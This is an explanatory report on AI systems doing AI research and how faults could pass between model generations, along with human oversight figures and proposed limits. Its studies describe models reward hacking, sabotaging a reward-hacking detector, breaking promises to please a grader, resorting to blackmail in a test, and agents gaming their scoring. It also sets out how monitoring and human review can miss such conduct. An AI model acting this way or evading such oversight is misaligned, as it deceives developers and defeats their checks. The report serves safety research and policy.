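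Faults can also pass through evaluation, a less obvious route than training data. AI companies increasingly rely on AI auditors, which question a new model across many scenarios before its release. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) found that an auditor trained under two simple reward schemes learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. They fixed this by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and by including models with nothing wrong. An auditor that learned to miss faults would let them through without the second look that a false alarm prompts.

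### Traits hidden in training data

Companies often train a new model, the student, on answers that an existing model, the teacher, has written. The student can pick up the teacher's traits even from data that seems unrelated to them. Anthropic published the best-known experiment on this in 2025 and called the effect subliminal learning. The researchers told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained another copy of the original model on those lists. The training raised how often the copy named the owl as its favorite animal from 12% to more than 60%. Misaligned behavior could spread in the same way.

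The researchers searched the data for signs of the traits, using AI classifiers and reading many examples themselves, but couldn't reliably find any. However, the traits did not pass when the teacher and student came from different base models. A teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed its traits to a student based on the same model but not to one based on Qwen2.5. A company may therefore have some protection when it trains a new base model from scratch, but not when it updates an existing one.

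This training was artificial because the researchers gave the teacher its trait on purpose. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports inheritance in a more realistic setting at Google DeepMind. Engels and Nanda examined a version of Google's Gemini that had gone through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (learning to imitate example answers) but not reinforcement learning. It had three traits that other models lacked: negative emotion, confusion about dates, and a tendency to resort to blackmail in a highly contrived test.

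Engels and Nanda traced the date confusion and the blackmail largely to the teacher. Deleting some small sets of prompts from the training data didn't remove these traits, but having a different model answer those prompts did. A company with a faulty teacher may therefore do better to replace it than to search its answers for the fault. Good behavior can pass on too, so a company can use a well-behaved model to teach later ones.

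### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

A fault can also begin in one part of a model's training and spread to the rest of its behavior. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks where cheating was possible, taken from Anthropic's real training. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers had it work on the code of their own safety project, it tried 12% of the time to sabotage a tool for detecting reward hacking.

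That comes close to deliberate influence on a successor, since a company could use such a tool to check its later models. The tasks were realistic, but the documents made cheating easier to discover than usual.

Developers can limit the spread by telling the model during training that a shortcut is acceptable, so that taking it no longer means defying them. This helps only partly, according to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The paper, by Apollo Research and OpenAI, studies reward-seeking, in which a model does whatever it believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because the model behaves well as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

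Højmark and colleagues therefore planted false beliefs about the grader by training two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the second copy's said the opposite. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise, for an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from the same reinforcement learning run.

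| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version gave much more weight to what the grader would reward. It was also more honest than the early version when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so its good behavior seems to have depended on that belief. Across 14 programming tests, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose during training, though more clearly on some tests than others.

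This study used real reinforcement learning, but only to train capabilities, not safety, so the released o3 may behave differently. The false documents and the forced choice were artificial.

The study also suggests that training a model to cheat makes it more reward-seeking. In OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, beliefs about the grader shifted behavior by 33 points on average. In a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests, the shift was 86 points.

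Reinforcement learning may not have this effect on every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project by the LessWrong user vigji (2026), repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear, though the project was small and doesn't overturn the o3 result.

### How reinforcement learning changes an inherited fault

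Reinforcement learning can make an inherited fault more common or remove it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats this much like natural selection. Suppose that a behavior appears in a fraction $\pi$ of a model's attempts, and that $\bar{A}$ is the average advantage of those attempts, meaning how far they score above other attempts at the same task. Each batch of training then changes the behavior's weight, on a logarithmic scale, by

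$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar{A}$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that depends on the training method. A behavior that lowers the score has a negative $\bar{A}$ and becomes rarer. With the same advantage, a behavior that appears in 10% of attempts gets ten times as strong a push as one that appears in 1%.

The report found that a behavior's frequency after fine-tuning and its advantage in reinforcement learning together predict its later development better than frequency alone. A student that inherits a habit of cheating starts reinforcement learning with more cheating for the training to reward. Confusion about dates probably lowers scores on many tasks, so the same training would tend to remove it.

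*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, December 2026) gives a more general mathematical account, tested on several reinforcement learning setups. The account predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many settings, such as reward-seeking.

Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 kinds of task instead of 10, with the same total computing power. A trick that works on only one kind of task gets a hundredth as much practice, but working out what the grader scores highly can earn a reward on all 1,000. The essay *Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a toy model, which can explain the effect but can't show how large it is in a commercial model. If the prediction is right, developers face a trade-off, because varied training also helps make models useful for many kinds of work.

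### The misalignment cycle

Apollo Research's *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) argues that faults could compound as agents take over AI R&D, and calls this a "misalignment cycle".

1. AI companies can't guarantee that their agents pursue the aims that developers intend.
2. Tests can't reliably tell a misaligned agent from an aligned one, partly because models increasingly recognize tests and change their behavior.
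3. Companies are handing agents more and more of AI R&D anyway. There is a significant chance that one of them will give part of it to a misaligned agent without knowing.
4. That agent could influence the training of its successor and sabotage the tests that would expose the result.
5. The successor would also be misaligned, but more capable, and would do the same to the model after it.

The argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion or on full recursive self-improvement. It needs only agents with enough access to affect training.

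There is good evidence for the first three steps. Agents have broken into other organizations' systems, and they lead a growing share of the work at Anthropic. Pistillo and colleagues also point out that standard tests failed to distinguish released models from "Hacker-Opus", a model that researchers trained to be misaligned.

The fourth step is less certain because an agent needs a reason as well as the means. A model whose only goal is a high score on its current task gains nothing if its successor shares its faults, but one with a lasting goal, such as avoiding changes to itself, might gain a lot. The experiment on o3 can't distinguish between them, because both would try to meet the grader's criteria while it was monitoring them.

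Systems can inherit faults by accident, so faults could build up even if no agent intended it. But the fifth step would still require each generation to pass on its faults without losing most of them.

### An illustration of how faults could add up

A simple equation shows why this matters. It is only an illustration, since it treats all of a model's faults as one number. Let $m_n$ be the severity of the faults in generation $n$. The next generation inherits them multiplied by a factor $a$, and its own training adds new faults of severity $b$:

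$$m_{n+1} = a\,m_n + b$$

Fault severity settles at $b/(1-a)$ if $a$ is below 1 and grows without limit if $a$ is above 1. In the table, $b$ and the severity of the first model's faults are both 1.

| $a$ | After 10 generations | After 20 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Settles at 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 8.9 | Settles at 10 |
| 1.0 | 11.0 | 21.0 | Grows by 1 each generation |
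| 1.1 | 18.5 | 64.0 | Grows faster and faster |

A value of $a$ below 1 can still be unsafe. At 0.9, the severity of the faults eventually levels off, but at ten times that of the first model. It would also be hard to tell early on whether a company's faults would level off or keep growing. After three generations, the severity would be 3.4 if $a$ were 0.9 and 4.6 if it were 1.1, and real measurements of misalignment are probably too rough to distinguish the two.

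The experiments don't give a value for $a$, but they suggest it differs from fault to fault. It would be close to zero for a trait that spreads only through subliminal learning if the next model is built on a different base model. It was clearly higher for Gemini's date confusion and blackmail, which survived attempts to filter them out. It could exceed 1 for a fault that raises the model's score, because reinforcement learning could make the inherited fault stronger than in the teacher.

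Reward-seeking in o3 grew during the training of a single model, so its growth is mainly evidence about $b$. It would also be evidence about $a$ if a successor inherited the tendency and the successor's training then strengthened it. Undetected cheating is therefore more worrying than an odd habit that makes a model less useful.

### Can agents find and remove the faults?

The main reply to the misalignment cycle is that agents can also repair the next model. Chan and colleagues, who warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors, agree that AI could speed up safety research too. In the illustration, suppose that an inherited fault would be multiplied by $p$ without any repairs, and that agents remove a share $d$ of it. Then

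$$a = p(1-d)$$

and $a$ stays below 1 if $d$ is greater than $1 - 1/p$. If a fault would otherwise grow by half in each generation, agents would have to remove more than a third of it.

Anthropic's April 2026 experiment tested whether agents can do alignment research at all. The problem was how a weak model can train a stronger one, which resembles people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success as

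$$\text{share of gap recovered} = \frac{s - w}{c - w}$$

where $w$ is the weak model's score, $s$ is the strong model's score after learning from the weak one, and $c$ is the score it reaches when it learns from correct answers. If $w$ were 60% and $c$ were 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would give a score of 64.6%, and recovering 97% would give 79.4%.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for a total of 800 hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Each started from a different vague suggestion, designed its own experiments, and shared its findings with the others. Their best method recovered 97%.

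The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so part of their success may have come from fitting that test. On new kinds of data, the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics but only 47% in programming, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Their second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics and made programming performance worse.

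Anthropic then used its own training systems to try one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model than those in the experiment. The method corrects doubtful labels by checking which of two answers the strong model prefers. The score rose by half a point, which could be chance. Claude's preferences on Anthropic's real data were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured these preferences too crudely, but they also say the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

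This failure doesn't show that the 97% method fails on large models. Anthropic's summary says that Anthropic tried the agents' "most effective" method, but the technical account describes that method as one that had recovered 78% rather than 97%.

The agents also cheated. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and skipped the weak model. Others worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic disqualified these results, but none of the researchers had predicted the tricks. An agent that cheats like this while repairing a model could report success without fixing the fault.

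A later study bears more directly on $d$. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten known faults to reduce, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In one test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap between that version's safety score and a perfect one. Anthropic's full alignment training, which the released Opus 4.8 went through, closed 72%.

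If agents removed 65% of every fault, $a$ would stay below 1 unless faults would otherwise almost triple in each generation. That assumption is too generous, because Sonnet 5 worked on faults that people had already identified and could check its progress with an automated test for them. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether repairs survive further reinforcement learning, which could bring back a fault that raises the score.

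If nobody has thought to test for a fault, agents have no score to improve, and $d$ for that fault could be close to zero. Agents might then remove the visible faults from each new model and leave the hidden ones, so successive models would look safer than they are.

Repairs may also take longer as the faults become harder to observe. In the main experiments, the agents could test an idea with about half an hour of training. A fault that appears only after an agent has worked for days could take many long runs to study. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

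## Can people still oversee AI that builds AI, and what limits are proposed?

People can still oversee AI that builds AI, but they now depend on other AI systems to select what to review. At Anthropic, people read about 50 transcripts of agents' work a week, out of an estimated 50 to 100 million. Proposed limits range from public reporting to an outright ban. Current law requires some AI companies to publish safety plans, but doesn't limit how much of their research they hand over to agents.

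### Work, review and decisions

Pistillo and colleagues divide the handover of AI R&D to AI systems into work, review and decisions. The handover of work has gone furthest. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time, and Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI R&D.

AI is also taking over review, because people slow the process down. Claude sessions at Anthropic spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. A company that keeps people in the process risks falling behind one that doesn't.

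*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a scale of AI adoption by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. Cherny places Anthropic at step 3, where people intervene only for exceptions, and says it is "pushing toward 4", where Claude starts most of the agents.

People still make the biggest decisions. OpenAI says its staff set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Anthropic is considering a rule that people must approve certain decisions, but hasn't said which ones. Pistillo and colleagues see approval as a critical point, because an agent that could approve a training run or relax the monitoring of other agents could steer research toward its own aims.

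Company-wide averages may not show when this happens, because Claude could lead every task in one line of research while leading only 26% of the work overall.

### How much do people read?

Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week as potentially harmful. The company says this is one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total between

$$\frac{100{,}000}{0.002} = 50 \text{ million} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{100{,}000}{0.001} = 100 \text{ million}$$

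People read about 50 of these transcripts, or one in every 2,000 flagged and at most one in a million overall. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. At OpenAI, between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions reach human review.

Many of the transcripts must be short, because if 30,000 agents worked around the clock and produced all of them, each would finish one every three to six minutes. A large share probably record routine work that nobody needs to read.

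The share that people read is also a poor measure of how good the oversight is, because the 50 transcripts aren't a random sample. AI systems filter and summarize the flags to select cases for people. If one transcript in a week were dangerous, the chance that a person would catch it is

$$P = f \times s \times r$$

where $f$ is the chance that the monitor flags it, $s$ the chance that it survives the filtering, and $r$ the chance that the reader recognizes the danger. With values of 90%, 50% and 90%, $P$ is about 40%. Picking 50 transcripts at random would give at best a one-in-a-million chance.

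Nobody has published all three values. Anthropic says it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summaries or the human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

Oversight also requires people to act quickly. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another 2.5 hours to stop the run. A crisis could also produce more serious cases than a small team can investigate in time. Pistillo and colleagues warn that an incident with 5,000 flags would take years to clear at 50 a week, which is too pessimistic because people already leave almost all flags to AI and could work faster in an emergency.

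### What AI review can and can't replace

AI can replace human reviewers where there is too much to read and the problem is easy to define. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for more cases like Claude's four break-ins during hacking tests. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed those and found all four known cases again. No team of people could have read so much, but people had already worked out what kind of incident to look for.

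People can also skip most of the reading when a computer can check the result. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. About 10,000 agents produced 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. One person reading full-time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to get through them. A proof checker can verify the final proof without anyone reading the rest, though people must still confirm that it proves the right statement. Most AI research has no such checker. A program can measure whether a new training method raises a score, but not whether the model is safe in situations nobody tested.

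Adding more AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 10% of problems independently, only 1% of problems get past both. If they are copies of the same model and miss the same problems, close to 10% may still get past both.

Human approval can also fail as a safeguard. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people's AI agents had secretly been told to favor one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have chosen it anyway, but it is a reason to test human reviewers as well as AI ones.

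An AI company could test its oversight the way the US Transportation Security Administration tests its officers. The agency adds images of fake weapons to live X-ray feeds and counts how many the officers spot. The company could likewise plant flaws and count how many get past both its monitors and its reviewers. Apollo Research has run tests like this on Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors, but no company has published one for its human reviewers.

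A test would need many planted flaws to show that reviewers rarely miss flaws. Even if reviewers caught all 50 planted flaws, they could still be missing up to about 6% of similar ones, at the 95% confidence level. The test also can't measure how reviewers would handle a kind of problem that nobody thought to plant.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in February. It argues that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably prevent many of the worst outcomes.

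In October, METR assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

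The low rating is based on the models' limited capability, which stops offering protection as they improve. Anthropic would then have to rely on the alignment training and monitoring that METR found unconvincing.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or block its publication. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

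On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). The report also says that Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis. Confidentiality can still keep evidence from the public, as it did in METR's November study of research speed.

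Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared evaluators like these to the government supervisors who work inside banks. The blogger SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. METR's harsh words in October are some evidence of independence, but the objection about authority still stands, because METR can only publish its view, whereas a regulator can order a bank to change.

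### Comparing the proposals

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Many AI companies and their critics share this aim but disagree about how to achieve it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further by outlawing superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people.

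| Proposal | What triggers it | Who decides | How others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | Nothing, since companies report regularly | Companies, or a government standard | Outside evaluators or government assessors |
| Comprehension audits | Staff can't explain the work they are responsible for | Independent auditors | Auditors choose the work and question the staff |
| Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait | A much stronger model is ready to help build the next | Lawmakers | Outside testing and evaluators inside companies |
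| OpenAI's evolving limits | A model reaches an agreed level of capability | AI companies, by agreement | Shared measurements and evidence of safeguards |
| Verified joint pause | An agreement to stop or slow down | The companies and countries that join | Checks on computing power, among others |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | A system is superintelligent or has listed "precursor" traits | Congress | Legal enforcement |

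### Reporting and comprehension audits

Some companies, such as Anthropic, already report voluntarily on their use of agents. Pistillo and colleagues want a US government standard for these reports, set by the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Companies would also report how many planted flaws their reviewers miss, how long flagged problems take to fix, and which decisions only people can make.

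Reporting alone does not slow automated AI research. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what level of any measure would make it limit its use of agents. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* suggests that policymakers set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research and give companies that cross one incentives to move people and computers to other work, such as developing applications for existing models.

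Bodkin and colleagues propose a more direct trigger. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose an important piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and question the people responsible, much as in the oral defense of a thesis. The staff can't use AI to answer. Together they must thoroughly understand the design, what the code does and how they carried out the work. They must also know the main results well, but they don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can do that well.

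If they fail, they must stop developing that piece of work, and any release that depends on it, until they fix the problem. After repeated failures, their unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases.

People's understanding of the code used to build AI appears to be declining. Bodkin and colleagues found that as the amount of code in leading open-source AI projects grows, people write fewer review comments per line. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam has said, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Audits could help even if auditors check only a small sample, because people who expect to answer for their decisions tend to check automated work more carefully.

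However, staff who know an audit is coming might have an agent teach them the code shortly beforehand. They would then understand it better than they would without an audit, but only after accepting the work. Audits also can't find a fault in a model's parameters that no person could explain. They work best as a limit on how fast agents produce work, since a company could move only as fast as its staff can understand that work.

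### Waiting periods and capability limits

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes a law that would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new, much stronger model to help build its successor. The law would also require outside testing and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause.

The older model could keep working during the wait, so research would slow down rather than stop. If a new model makes research $g$ times as fast as the old one did, companies replace their models every $T$ days, and the wait lasts $w$ days, then

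$$\text{share of progress lost} = \frac{w}{T}\left(1 - \frac{1}{g}\right)$$

With a twofold speedup, a 180-day cycle and a 75-day wait, the company loses 21% of the progress it would otherwise have made. If the cycle shrinks to 90 days, the loss rises to 42%. The wait therefore slows companies more as research speeds up, which is when people most need extra time to test each model.

The rule depends on what "much stronger" means. A company could release a series of small improvements, none of them large enough to trigger a wait. Lawmakers could prevent this by measuring each new model's improvement over the last model that went through a full wait.

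OpenAI's proposal ties limits to capability itself. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss is often expressed as perplexity:

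$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

If a model's loss fell from 2.0 to 1.9, its perplexity would fall from about 7.4 to 6.7. Companies can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so they could predict when they would reach a limit.

Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures in response and offered to work on shared measures. But he argues that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure. The Darwin Gödel Machine is an example of the first problem. Its new harness made an agent much better at fixing bugs without changing the model's loss.

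### A joint pause or a ban

Anthropic wrote in a June essay on recursive self-improvement that the world may need a global mechanism for credibly slowing or pausing frontier AI development, according to a summary by the Chinese site 53AI. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Both ask for a way to stop together if it becomes necessary, not for a stop now. A company may be more willing to accept this if it can confirm that its rivals have stopped too.

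Sanders and Casar want to act before such an agreement is reached. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, and an article in Reason (November 2026) argues that this would criminalize AI that people already use. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

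A narrower ban must still specify, for example, whether an agent may rewrite its own harness. Bodkin and colleagues quote a researcher who considers any precise rule a compromise: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that motivated it. Even so, a clear rule that covers only part of the danger may be more useful than a broad rule that nobody can apply.

### Regulatory capture, concealment and foreign competition

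David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. The concern is reasonable because a large company can afford inspections and legal work that might ruin a small one. Amodei's rules would apply only to developers of the most advanced models, which would protect most startups but not a new company trying to catch up with the leaders.

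A waiting period that applied only to models stronger than any already in use would mainly slow the leading companies. One that applied whenever a company greatly improved on its own last model would also slow companies trying to catch up, which would benefit the leaders.

Concealment is a problem for almost every proposal, because a company could secretly use a forbidden model in its own research. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic's answer is to point to computing power, which it says is among the easiest inputs to verify. But outsiders need access to verify it well, and Kaplan says public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have usually been too high. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organizations, which would make it harder to hide a large project. However, METR's recent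 study was meant to check how Anthropic divided its computing power, and Anthropic dropped that check.

The other common objection is that foreign companies would overtake those that slow down. President Trump said in November, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they don't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. In the example above, a rival that ignored the wait would gain about 38 days in each 180-day cycle, so a six-month lead would last almost two and a half years. A country with a clear lead could therefore wait in each cycle for a while and stay ahead, but it would lose its lead during a long pause that its rivals ignored.

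An international agreement would remove much of this problem if countries could verify that others were complying. Verification would require them to let outsiders inspect work they regard as secret, and AI companies already withhold such information for fear of helping competitors.

### When OpenAI restricted one model

OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 show how a limit can shift work instead of reducing it. Over the following week, computing power for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%, but a rise elsewhere offset about 85% of that drop. The total reduction was only about 9 units for every 100 that models of that class had been using.

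OpenAI's concern was one model's hacking abilities, so it had no reason to leave the freed computers idle. The restriction may have worked as intended. But if OpenAI had aimed to slow AI research as a whole, the restriction would have achieved much less than the 59.2% suggests. This case covers only one company in one week, and a longer restriction could have a different effect.

IFP's proposal would deliberately move computing power from the restricted model to other work, which makes sense if that work is safer. A regulator would therefore need to know both how much computing power a company moved and where it went.

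### What the law requires now

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a transparency report for each new frontier model. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using such models internally. New York has passed a similar law.

The California law counts a model as a frontier model only if it was trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Kaplan says most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. The duty to report on each new frontier model may therefore not cover some of the systems that contribute most to AI research.

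Companies that signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice have promised to share safety reports on their models with the EU's AI Office. The EU's AI Act also requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do. The Act doesn't say how well overseers must understand the systems. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review (July 2026).

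These laws mostly don't require companies to disclose how much review and decision-making they have handed to agents. Several bills in the US Congress would give the government more power. The FRONTIER Act would require safety frameworks nationwide and let the Secretary of Commerce act in an emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act would give emergency powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security. California may address disclosure sooner, since its Government Operations Agency has recommended that the state require companies to report how much of their AI R&D they have automated.
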